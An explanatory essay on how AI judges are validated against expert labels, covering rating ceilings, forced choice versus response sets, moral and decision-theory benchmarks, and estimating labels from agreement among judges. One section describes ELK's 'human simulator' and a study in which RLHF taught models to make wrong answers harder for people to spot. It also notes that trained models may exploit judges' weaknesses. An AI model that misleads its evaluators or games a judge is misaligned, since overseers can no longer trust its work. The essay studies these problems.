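The comparison favours the raters somewhat, because each rater's final scores are part of the average. With four raters, leaving a person's own scores out would increase their distance from the average by about a third. The raters' final losses would still be no higher than about 0.09, well below GPT-5's. The raters also did better on a second measure, based only on whether a judge puts critiques of the same position in the right order, but GPT-5's margin of error was too wide to conclude much from this.

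Many of the early disagreements came from mistakes. Raters had overlooked a possible meaning of a text, or had misjudged by eye what proportion of a critique was true. After discussion, all raters were within 0.3 of each other on the vast majority of critiques that had caused large disagreements.

Two disagreements remained large besides the one about the freedom critique. In one, raters interpreted a text differently and found each other's interpretations implausible. The other concerned a critique of a proposal that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if housing quotas fail. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Oesterheld rated its strength 0.20, Nguyen 0.45, Emery Cooper 0.50 and Kastner 0.70.

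The raters disagreed about how far the proposal already took this objection into account. Anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that people like to choose their own homes, but the proposal never mentions a right to do so or explains why equality should outweigh it. The four overall ratings average 0.42, so an AI judge that gave the same rating as Oesterheld, 0.13, would lose points, even though his rating doesn't look like a mistake.

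### Why a perfect judge would score about 85

The August 2026 leaderboard uses a different score. According to Epoch AI, this score is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ignores differences of scale, so a model that always gave half the experts' average rating would still score 100.

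The estimated ceiling of about 85 comes from agreement among the experts. To see how, suppose that two people rate many critiques, and that each rating is the critique's true quality plus an error. Let the variance of each person's ratings, a measure of how spread out they are, be 100. Differences in true quality account for 72 of this and errors for the other 28. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true quality, then:

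> Correlation between the two raters = 72/100 = 0.72
>
> Correlation between the true quality and either rater = √(72/100) ≈ 0.85

A perfect judge outputs the true quality. It correlates better with each rater than the raters do with each other, because its own ratings contain no errors. But it can't predict the raters' random errors, so its correlation with them can't reach 1. When raters correlate with each other at 0.72, researchers estimate this ceiling by taking the square root of 0.72. Uto (2026) uses the same theory to estimate the best score an ideal essay-marking program could get against fallible human marks.

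The ceiling depends on how many people supply each label. If each label were the average of two such raters' scores, some of their errors would cancel, and a perfect judge would correlate with the labels at about 0.91.

Errors that the raters share are more damaging. Suppose both raters are too easily impressed by a kind of objection that is fashionable in their field. Of the 72 points of variance they share, 50 come from true quality and 22 from this error. The raters still correlate at 0.72, and researchers still calculate a ceiling of 0.85. But the perfect judge now correlates with each rater at only √0.50, or about 0.71, while a judge who shares their error reaches 0.85. The worse judge therefore scores higher, and researchers can't detect this from the ratings.

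Cooper and colleagues' raters work together and may well share some errors. Raters give their first ratings without seeing anyone else's, so agreement between first ratings is a safer basis for a ceiling than agreement after discussion, when one person's mistake can spread to the others.

A defender of the constitutive reading could allow for a ceiling below 100 by defining the correct label as the average that raters like these would give if they rated the critique repeatedly. Test theorists often define a "true score" in much this way. Any single rating can then be wrong, and a perfect judge would score less than 100. But an error that all the raters share would no longer count as one, because it would be part of the average.

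In August 2026, the best models still scored well below 85 on LMCA, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would get close to that score in about a year. LMCA makes up 60% of the team's Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are consistent, and DTBench, which tests reasoning about decision theory. The ceiling for the index is about 91, and the highest score was 73.6, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Since the other two benchmarks can contribute at most 40 points, Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA.

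### A judge who is better than the experts

An AI judge that noticed something the experts had missed would cause trouble for the constitutive reading:

1. The correct label is the rating that the experts gave.
2. An AI judge finds a real flaw in a critique that the experts rated highly, and gives it a low rating.
3. By 1, the AI judge's rating is wrong.
4. But when the experts see the flaw, they agree that the AI judge was right.
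5. So the experts themselves have reason to reject 1.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for AI answers to questions about the news, in which an AI judge checks factual claims and experts' labels are the standard. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim had an identifiable problem that made its truth debatable. One answer, for example, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. When the experts' labels define the correct answer, all of these verdicts count as mistakes by the AI judge.

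The debatable cases do not support the argument. The guidelines required experts to call a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and to call it true if there was room for legitimate disagreement. So an AI judge that rejected a debatable claim was wrong under those rules. The claim about Iran looks like a better example, because whether any restrictions remained does not depend on the guidelines.

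Philosophical arguments usually have no such fact to check, so an AI judge could show that it was right only by giving reasons that the experts accept. Emery Cooper allows for this by rechecking the ratings on which she disagrees most with the strongest models, which would be pointless if her first rating made the label correct. In the 2025 rating test, seeing the models' ratings seemed to help much less than double-checking her own, but better models' ratings may reveal more mistakes.

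One might therefore redefine the correct label as what the experts would say after hearing the AI judge's reasons. The AI judge would then count as right whether it found a real flaw or talked the experts into a mistake.

### An AI that misleads the expert

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described a version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. They train part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Training rewards the reporter when its answer matches the one people give after watching the footage.

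Two different reporters could do well in this training. A direct translator reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that instead. As long as the footage is accurate, both give the same answers. But if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there.

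If the correct label is what a person says after watching the footage, the human simulator is right about the stolen diamond and the direct translator is wrong. Training will also favour the simulator if some of the examples contain tricks that fool people. Hardly anyone would accept this definition for diamonds, because the diamond is either in the vault or not. But a human simulator could also answer questions about arguments, by predicting which critiques Emery Cooper would find convincing. On the constitutive reading, where her verdicts define the correct label, predicting them perfectly would be the same as judging perfectly.

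The problem gets worse if the AI also produces what the expert sees. An AI that writes critiques can get higher ratings by writing better ones, or by writing ones whose flaws are harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that training on human approval can make a model's errors harder to spot. After such training, models were no better at the tasks, but they were better at convincing people who had 3 to 10 minutes to check an answer. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for computer programs. The researchers had not told the models to mislead anyone. They could detect the effect because they had independent ground truth for both tasks, which people who rate philosophical arguments do not have.

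A defender of the constitutive reading might add to the conditions *C* that nobody has misled the expert. If "misled" means caused to give the wrong rating, the definition becomes trivial. Requiring that the expert has inspected the vault in person would be more specific, but an argument has nothing comparable to inspect. Requiring that the expert first read the best objections a second AI can find would be specific enough and would probably help, but the expert could still make mistakes by failing to understand a good objection or believing a bad one.

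### What the rubric, blind rating and revision add

Defenders of expert labels can reasonably object that these arguments treat the label as whatever an expert happens to say, whereas Cooper and colleagues constrain how experts rate. The rubric defines what each score means, which makes some ratings plainly wrong. For example, a rater would break the rules by giving a critique a strength of 0.9 because it cites the majority of philosophers. Raters do not see who wrote a critique or how others rated it, so reputation and a wish to conform should not affect the score, although raters can often recognise AI-written critiques. They change their ratings only when someone gives them a reason, and the dataset keeps the original ratings.

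These measures make the ratings much better evidence than one person's unexplained opinion. The fall in disagreement during the rating test partly supports this, since it came largely from correcting misreadings and careless estimates. But Enoch's point about idealized judges also applies here, because the natural reason for each measure is to avoid wrong ratings.

The complaint also supports a better constitutive reading, which defines the correct label as the rating that people would reach by following the whole procedure. This reading cannot account for errors that the procedure fails to catch, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.

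Research on expertise gives a reason to take such errors seriously. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) draws on work by psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a subject has regularities to learn and experts get enough practice with feedback. Chess players find out quickly whether a move was bad, but a philosopher who overrates a critique may never find out, because the feedback from discussion consists of the judgements of colleagues, who may make similar mistakes.

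The evidential reading fits LMCA better because it lets someone trust the ratings near 0 and 1, where raters could usually point to a clear consideration, and put much less weight on the difference between 0.4 and 0.5.

### Teaching a model to rate like the experts

Expert ratings are expensive, so researchers train AI judges to reproduce them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes how the LMCA team did this with Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model. The model rates each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning, and the team averages the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Training moves these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. It therefore penalises a near miss only slightly, which makes sense if the rating is uncertain.

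Training closed about half of the gap between the model and Claude Opus 4.8 on critiques the model had not seen. In one of five splits of the data, the model's ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training critiques, and to 0.053 in a follow-up run of twelve passes. The model improved mostly because it stopped overrating bad critiques, especially fluent ones written by AI models.

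To test whether the model had learned only to distrust a certain style, the team reworded the critiques and translated them into Mandarin. The improvement survived rewording in every split, but in Mandarin the model got worse in two splits. Stopping the training early may be part of the reason, since in another split, training for twelve passes instead of three reduced the error in Mandarin from 0.084 to 0.055. The model had evidently not just memorised phrases, but the team notes that it could still be using superficial cues that survive a paraphrase.

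Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique in LMCA, so a model trained on it could also be learning habits of hers that other experts do not share. This would bring its ratings closer to the labels without making it a better judge of arguments. The model might then score above the ceiling of 85, because that ceiling is calculated from agreement between different experts and treats one person's habits as unpredictable noise. Comparing the model's ratings with Kastner's or Nguyen's on the same critiques would help show whether this was happening.

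The team's next step would be to use such judges to train other models to reason better. The models would be rewarded when a judge that imitates an expert rates their output highly, and the team expects them to find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Researchers also use the labels to check whether unrelated training has side effects. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* reports that teaching models to avoid risk left their conceptual reasoning largely unchanged, measured partly by how closely their ratings matched LMCA's.

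### Editorial standards for the news

Forum AI, the organisation behind NewsBench, bases its labels on written editorial standards. Its researchers develop these from interviews with senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals about how they assess answers to political questions. Other specialists apply the standards to AI-written answers, and a senior expert settles their disagreements. The researchers use the resulting "gold labels" to adjust and test AI judges. They fix the standards before adjusting the judges, so nobody can change what a label means to make a judge look better.

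Wilde and colleagues report agreement between experts as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They use F1 to measure how well the AI judges match the gold labels. A judge scores 1 if it finds every case of each kind and raises no false alarms.

| What the label is about | Agreement between experts (alpha) | AI judge against gold labels (F1) |
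|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Truth of a factual claim | 0.39 | 0.75 |

Experts agreed least about whether factual claims were true, although these are the labels that most clearly have independent ground truth. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly regard the UN Security Council as having a serious legitimacy problem. Experts could agree on what governments had said but disagree about whether it supported "most". By contrast, the rules for neutrality are a flowchart with examples, so high agreement about neutrality may mostly reflect how detailed the rules are.

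Some of the standards are choices. Under them, Al Jazeera counts as state-controlled, while the BBC counts as state-funded but editorially independent. An answer that argues for one side counts as neutral if the user asked for that, and refusing such a request counts as a failure of neutrality. Wilde and colleagues do not claim that their definition of neutrality is the best one. A constitutive reading suits such labels fairly well, as long as readers understand that a "neutral" answer is one that passes these rules. It does not suit the labels for factual claims, because the experts could have got those wrong.

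Once an AI judge has learned the standards, it can rate far more answers than the experts could. NewsBench's judges rated about 12,500 answers. They found no false claims in 91.1% of GPT-5.5's answers, compared with 58.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.5 may be more accurate, but the judge that checks claims runs partly on GPT-5.5, so it may miss errors that GPT-5.5 would also make. The judge can look things up online, which reduces this risk, but the researchers tested it against experts on only about 300 claims.

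Goldfarb and colleagues tested whether AI judges need the experts' guidance. They asked two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to write their own rubrics for the quality of sources, then compared judges using those rubrics with one using the experts' standards. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the expert-guided judge scored 0.79 for identifying bad sources, against 0.30 for Codex's judge and 0.03 for Claude Code's. The researchers conclude that a capable model cannot recover expert standards by itself.

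But the test defines a bad source partly by the experts' own categories, such as commercial content, and the coding agents scored badly partly because nobody had told them about these categories and they had not guessed them. The result does show that the experts' definition is substantive, since the agents could not infer it from the words "source quality" alone. To show that the expert-guided judge is better at recognising unreliable sources, the researchers would need a separate measure of reliability, such as how often each source turned out to be wrong.

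Goldfarb and colleagues recognise this limit, writing that expert consensus "is not the same as objective truth" and that another, equally qualified panel might have produced different labels. Their experts sometimes disagree even after discussing a case that no one has misread. A larger group then decides, by majority vote if necessary, and an AI judge that sides with the minority is marked wrong. The researchers plan to record such cases as ambiguous in future instead of giving each one a single label.

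## Cases with more than one acceptable label

Marking an AI judge wrong for siding with a minority of experts is fair only if the case has one correct label. A three-to-two vote doesn't show whether there is only one, because experts can split that way for different reasons.

### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreements come from error. Suppose two people check whether a long critique mentions Descartes, and one of them skips the page that mentions him. Only one label is correct, and the person who skipped the page will normally accept it once the other points to the mention. Careful people can also be wrong, for example when they guess at something nobody yet knows.

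Sometimes an item has more than one acceptable label because it is ambiguous. Suppose an office's notice reads "Closed Monday and Tuesday afternoon", and raters have to say whether the office is closed on Monday morning. The correct label is "yes" if "afternoon" applies only to Tuesday and "no" if it applies to both days, so both labels are acceptable unless the context shows which reading is right. Developers can often solve this by supplying the context.

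The property being labelled can be vague. In Ng's example of inspecting products for damage, two people can agree that a scratch is 2 mm long and still disagree about whether it is significant. Clear cases have a single correct label, but on most views of vagueness, borderline cases do not have one until someone sets a cutoff. Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On that view, the scratch has a single correct label, but developers cannot score an AI against it.

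People may also differ in their values. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel et al., 2025) includes a case in which a virus threatens to paralyse four patients. A fifth patient's bone marrow could save them, but the procedure would paralyse that patient. Two people can understand this case perfectly and mean the same by "should", yet disagree about whether doctors should go ahead, because one cares more about how many people end up paralysed and the other about not sacrificing one person for others. Philosophers disagree about whether such a case has a single correct label. Many moral realists would say that one of the two people is mistaken, while a relativist could say that each is right by their own standards.

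One can often identify the source of a disagreement by what resolves it. Pointing out a slip resolves a disagreement caused by an error, adding context resolves one caused by ambiguity, and setting a cutoff resolves one caused by vagueness. People who still disagree after all that may differ in their values, but an observer would find this hard to distinguish from a persistent error. The few large disagreements that remained after hours of discussion among LMCA's raters could have either cause.

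### Forced choices and response sets

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what happens when raters may consider more than one rating of the same item correct, a condition they call rating indeterminacy. According to the page that accompanies their code, it arises from ambiguity, vagueness and fundamental disagreement among raters.

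Most evaluations use forced choice, in which each rater must pick one option. If a rater finds two options reasonable, the evaluation records only the one they pick. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, in which the rater marks every option they consider reasonable.

A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both. Forced choice loses information because it records these three sets with only two answers. Developers can avoid this by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Each response set then has its own answer, and Guerdan and colleagues call the task fully specified.

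The lost information can change which AI judge looks better. Suppose raters decide whether each of ten chatbot replies is helpful. Three are plainly helpful, three are plainly unhelpful, and four are accurate but very long. A reader who wants detail would find the long replies helpful and a reader in a hurry would not, so the raters consider both answers reasonable. When they have to choose one, they all label the long replies unhelpful.

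| Replies | Raters' forced choice | Raters' response set | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 plainly helpful | Yes | Yes | Yes to 2, no to 1 | Yes to all |
| 3 plainly unhelpful | No | No | No to 2, yes to 1 | No to all |
| 4 accurate but long | No | Yes and no | No to all | Yes to all |
| **Score against forced choices** | | | **8 out of 10** | **6 out of 10** |
| **Score against response sets** | | | **8 out of 10** | **10 out of 10** |

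Judge A mislabels two replies that have only one acceptable label. It still scores higher under forced choice because it happens to break ties the same way as the raters. Judge B makes no such mistakes but loses four points for answers that every rater considers reasonable. A developer who relied on forced choices would pick the worse judge.

### Hard and soft labels

Raters usually agree less than this, so researchers have to combine their answers. Suppose 100 people rate whether a reply is toxic. When forced to choose, 30 say yes and 70 say no, but 9 of those who say yes would also have accepted no, and 21 of those who say no would also have accepted yes. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish four ways of turning such answers into a label, each with its own measures of agreement.

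| Raters give | Way of combining | Label for this reply | Measure of an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | Hard: the most common choice | No | Hit rate, the share of items on which the judge gives the same answer, or a statistic that corrects for chance |
| One choice | Soft: the share choosing each option | Yes 30%, no 70% | How far the spread of the judge's answers is from the raters', for example by Kullback–Leibler divergence |
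| A response set | Hard: a list of acceptable options | Yes and no | Coverage, or whether the judge's answer is on the list |
| A response set | Soft: the share marking each option | Yes 51%, no 79% | Mean squared error, the average squared difference between the judge's shares and the raters' |

The shares in the last row add up to more than 100% because 30 people mark both options.

A soft label based on forced choices can't distinguish people who disagree from people who accept both answers. If 30 of 100 people answer yes and 70 answer no, each person may accept only the answer they gave, or all 100 may accept both answers and 30 happened to pick yes. In the first case 30 people accept yes and in the second all 100 do, and asking more people the same question would not show which case is true.

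Guerdan and colleagues express this in an equation:

> *O* = *F*(*E*θ)

Here θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would consistently give when working carefully. *E* contains the probabilities that a slip turns one response set into another, and *F* contains the probabilities that a rater with a given response set picks each option. *O* is the resulting distribution of forced choices, which is usually the only data researchers have. Unless the task is fully specified, infinitely many distributions of response sets could produce the same forced choices.

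For a yes-or-no question, the missing information comes down to one number, β, the probability that someone who chose no would also have accepted yes:

> Share accepting yes = share choosing yes + β × share choosing no

In the example, β is 21/70, or 0.3, which gives 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.51. A developer who blocks every reply that at least half of the raters would accept calling toxic would therefore block this one if they used the response sets, but let it through if they used the forced choices.

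The cutoff of one half is a policy choice, as Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge. It gives every reply a single label again, just as an agreed cutoff does for scratches. The raters' answers are evidence of how many people find "toxic" an acceptable description, but not of how many it should take to block a reply.

### How much worse the chosen judge can be

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They picked the best judge by each measure of agreement, then checked how well it decided which outputs to block and how well it estimated the proportion of outputs with the property. Standard validation, which relies on forced choices, picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked using response sets. An early draft, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the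 Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), gave 34%, but for only one task and five judges. In an example on the page for the code, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, comes fourth under forced choice.

The main cause is that AI judges break ties differently from one another, and presumably from people. Guerdan and colleagues measured this directly by asking the models for both kinds of answer. When the models rated the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53, so a model that had called a summary not fluent would also have accepted the opposite answer between about a tenth and half of the time, depending on the model. On this task, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one measure based on forced choices, but using it instead of Claude added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated proportion of fluent summaries.

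The figure of 31% is a maximum, and it depends on an assumption about the human raters. The existing datasets contained only their forced choices, so the researchers reconstructed the response sets they would have given by assuming values of β within the range measured for the AI judges. They also used the same β for every item in a task, although people are surely less likely to accept both answers for a plain insult than for a borderline joke. The experiments show that forced choice can mislead developers badly if people are about as undecided as the models, but they do not measure how undecided people are.

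Finding out would take fairly little work, since about 100 items with both kinds of rating were enough in the experiments to estimate β and pick judges almost as good as those picked with complete information. If researchers have only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the whole spread of answers instead of the most common one. Their method does not directly cover continuous scales, such as LMCA's scores from 0 to 1.

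Response sets do not remove the problem of errors that raters share. In the equation, an error is a departure from what a rater would say when careful, so a mistake that a rater would make even when careful counts as a reasonable interpretation.

### Moral evaluations and pluralism

Disagreement about values is the hardest of the four sources to remove, but most evaluations of moral judgement still use a single standard. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the AAAI 2026 conference, covers 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compare the models' verdicts with a reference standard, which may come from crowdworkers or experts. Only 10 papers assess whether a verdict is reasonable, meaning that it falls within acceptable moral limits even if it differs from a particular reference answer.

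Snoswell and colleagues object that when people can reasonably disagree, there is often no single correct moral answer for a model to match. Reasonable disagreement alone does not establish this. Mathematicians could reasonably disagree about whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true before anyone had proved it, and it was true all along. But even if there is a single correct answer, when reasonable people reject a label and nobody can show that they are wrong, the fact that a model also rejects it is not enough to show that the model is a poor moral judge.

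This argument does not discredit all 52 papers, because some moral questions are easy. No reasonable person thinks it is fine to torture a stranger for fun, so a benchmark can fairly give that question one label. But harder cases are common. The scenarios in 30 of the 69 papers explicitly involve conflicting values, so at least 13 papers combine such scenarios with a reference standard, though not necessarily for the same items.

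Assessing reasonableness instead of accuracy requires a definition of "reasonable". If a reasonable verdict is one that a good moral judge could accept, the definition is trivial. A substantive definition might count a verdict as reasonable if at least a fifth of raters include it in their response sets, but this would make a common prejudice reasonable. Another might require support from at least one major moral theory, but someone would have to decide which theories are major. For the bone-marrow case, either substantive definition would probably be fairer than a single label, since each is likely to allow both answers.

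Researchers can test consistency without defining the right verdict, and 28 of the papers do so. If a model's verdict on an act changes from approval to condemnation when someone rewords the description without changing the facts, at least one of the verdicts is wrong or arbitrary. Passing such a test doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because a model can give cruel verdicts consistently.

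### Questions with no consensus

Radharapu and colleagues built a benchmark of questions on which people disagree and treated neutrality as the appropriate response. The benchmark draws on ten datasets in seven categories, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, cultural norms and unsolved problems. Each question has two opposing answers. Where the researchers had human answers, they generally kept a question only if no more than 70% of those answers were the same. For two of the datasets, which had 25 answers per question, this means a split of 17 to 8 or closer.

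The researchers tested five models in different roles. When asked for an answer and allowed to call the matter debatable, the models often stayed neutral. They were much more likely to take a side when they judged two short texts defending opposite answers or took part in debates. The researchers conclude that a model's neutrality in conversation doesn't carry over to judging.

That conclusion matters to anyone who uses AI judges to train other models, but a judge can prefer one text without taking its side on the question. The instructions told the judges to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. Someone who thinks live and recorded music are equally enjoyable can still find the case for live music better written. Radharapu and colleagues themselves found that the judges prioritised reasoning and presentation. To prove that a judge was biased, one would have to show that it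 favoured the same side when the texts were equally good.

Neutral replies are also right for different reasons in different parts of the benchmark. The question of whether there are parallel universes presumably has a single correct answer, but nobody knows it, so a neutral reply expresses ignorance. Whether it is proper to give gifts with both hands or only the right hand depends on the country, and a good answer would point out that the question doesn't specify one. Both answers to whether live music is more enjoyable may be acceptable as they stand. Labelling all three questions "neutral" treats these replies as equivalent, although a model that said there was no fact about parallel universes would be mistaken.

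### Right answers and attitudes in decision theory

Thirteen of the papers covered in *Beyond Verdicts* test whether researchers can steer a model towards a particular moral outlook. This suggests a way to get a single label even when people dispute values, since people who disagree about what is right may still agree about what a given theory implies. DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, relies on this kind of agreement. Epoch AI describes 407 of the questions as capability questions with objectively correct answers, and the other 130 as questions about a model's attitudes.

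Newcomb's problem is the standard example. You can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. According to causal decision theory (CDT), you should take both, because your choice cannot change what is in the closed box, and taking both always gets you $1,000 more. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), you should take only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a forum post on how models answer such problems, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which taking both boxes was the most popular answer, at about 39%.

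If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value of taking one box under EDT is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The expected value of taking both is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. Defenders of CDT can accept this calculation and still take both boxes. "What does EDT recommend here?" therefore has a single correct label whichever theory is right, but the two sides don't agree on a label for "What would you do?"

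Cooper and colleagues include only the capability questions in their Conceptual Reasoning Index. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and Emery Cooper independently checked them all. Random guessing would score 40%, and the team expects correct answers to score 100% or very close to it. Claude Fable 5 got 98% right, which would be surprising if many of the labels depended on a disputed opinion.

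However, it is not always clear what a theory recommends. In the Smoking Lesion problem, smoking does not cause cancer, but a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. On a simple reading, EDT advises against smoking, because smoking is evidence that you have the lesion. Defenders of EDT reply that someone who has already noticed their urge to smoke learns nothing more about the lesion from smoking, so EDT allows them to smoke. Labelling "don't smoke" as EDT's answer would take a side in this dispute. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an Anthropic model, DTBench's team explains that the dataset contains very few problems of this kind and does not assume that EDT forbids smoking. The team has mostly left out cases where the line between capabilities and attitudes would be contested, which makes the line easier to draw.

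Researchers also label each answer to the attitude questions by whether it agrees with EDT or CDT, and these labels can mislead. In one question, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Must the assistant warn the programmer? Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer. But as Emery Cooper points out, the answer also depends on other things, presumably including how much an assistant should volunteer. Cooper calls such questions "confounded". Even a clear answer in favour of EDT's recommendation doesn't show that a model accepts EDT, because functional decision theory gives the same recommendation in nearly all of the dataset's problems. Opus 4.7 says it doesn't endorse EDT when asked directly.

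Epoch AI says the attitude questions are unscored because they have "no objectively correct answers". This takes a side, because many defenders of CDT think that taking both boxes is objectively correct, and many defenders of EDT think the same about taking one. The developers need only say that they cannot mark either answer wrong without assuming a disputed theory. This weaker claim leaves open whether one of the theories is right, and whether a model that follows the wrong one lacks an important ability.

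A question about what to do can still have a right answer that both theories support. The forum post reports how several models responded when asked whether they would change their choice if the $1 million were replaced with $1,001. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff under EDT is about $991 for one box and about $1,010 for both, so EDT now recommends taking both, as CDT does. DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4 both did this calculation. DeepSeek switched to taking both boxes, but Grok still took one.

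A benchmark's developers could mark Grok's choice wrong without deciding between EDT and CDT, but they would still have to assume that these are the theories that matter. Someone might hold that a person should stick to taking one box whatever the amounts, and they would have to judge whether that view is reasonable enough to make both answers acceptable.

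## Estimating the correct label from agreement among judges

When there is no answer key, researchers can have several judges label the same items and use their agreement to estimate which labels are correct and how accurate each judge is. In 1979, long before AI judges, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published such a method for estimating doctors' error rates when nobody knew the right assessment of each patient.

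### The Dawid–Skene model

The model assumes that each item has one correct label, *T*, which nobody observes, and that each judge has fixed error rates. One judge might call 90% of helpful replies helpful, but also 20% of unhelpful ones.

The model also assumes that judges' errors are independent given the correct label, as *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains. If we know that a reply is unhelpful, learning that one judge wrongly called it helpful tells us nothing about whether another judge did. The probability that the judges give labels *l*₁, *l*₂ and *l*₃ is then a sum over the possible correct labels *t*:

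> P(*l*₁, *l*₂, *l*₃) = Σ P(*T* = *t*) × P(*l*₁ | *t*) × P(*l*₂ | *t*) × P(*l*₃ | *t*)

The method is to look for the error rates that make the observed labels most probable. A computer can start by treating the majority vote on each item as correct and estimating each judge's error rates from that. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to judges with lower error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

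Sorting items into a few classes is an approximation if quality is continuous, as the strength of a critique seems to be. *AGORA* (2026) points out that, in that case, even with more items the estimates converge only on the best-fitting set of classes, which differs from the true model.

### Three judges and no answer key

A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that every question has a yes-or-no answer and that each judge is equally accurate whether the answer is yes or no. Two judges with accuracies *p* and *q* agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is:

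> *a* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − *p* − *q* + 2*pq*

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a product:

> 2*a* − 1 = 1 − 2*p* − 2*q* + 4*pq* = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

The quantity 2*p* − 1 is a judge's edge over guessing, which is 0 for someone who tosses a coin and 1 for someone who is always right. Suppose that judges A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If their edges are *u*, *v* and *w*, then:

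> *uv* = 0.48, *uw* = 0.32, *vw* = 0.24
>
> *u*² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So *u* can be 0.8, which makes *v* 0.6 and *w* 0.4. The accuracies are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and we have found them without knowing any of the correct answers.

But *u* can also be −0.8, which makes *v* −0.6 and *w* −0.4. The accuracies are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and every inferred label is reversed. Judges who are nearly always wrong agree with one another exactly as often as judges who are nearly always right, so researchers have to choose between the two solutions on other grounds. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* chooses the one that fits the majority vote better. This is sensible when most judges do better than guessing, but it can fail because some questions mislead most people.

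The accuracies also show how much weight to give each vote. Suppose that A says yes, B and C say no, and yes and no are equally common. If the answer is yes, these votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.054. If the answer is no, their probability is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.056. The majority is therefore only slightly more likely to be right than A.

These estimates depend on the judges' errors being independent. If they aren't, C, whom the method ranks last, could be right about every item. A would then be right about 66% of items and B about 62%, and they would still agree on 74% if they were both wrong about the same 23%.

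Copies of the same judge cause a worse problem. Suppose A and B are copies of a model that is right 70% of the time, while C works independently and is right 80% of the time. A and B always agree, and each agrees with C on 62% of items. The same equations give an estimated accuracy of 100% for A and B and 62% for C, so the method adopts the copies' label for every item.

### What the hidden variable is

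Now suppose the three judges are asked to label replies as helpful or unhelpful but respond to length instead. A calls 90% of long replies and 10% of short ones helpful. B does so for 80% and 20%, and C for 70% and 30%. If their errors about length are independent, A and B agree on 74% of replies, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. These are the same rates as before, so the method again gives the judges accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

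These are the judges' accuracies at detecting length. If exactly half of the long replies and half of the short ones are helpful, each judge is right about helpfulness half the time. The method's estimated labels therefore track length, even though they are meant to represent helpfulness. Labelling more replies would make the estimates more precise without correcting this error. A fourth judge would provide a partial test of independence, because there would be six rates of agreement and only four accuracies to estimate. But if that judge also responded to length, the panel would pass the test, because the judges' errors about length are independent.

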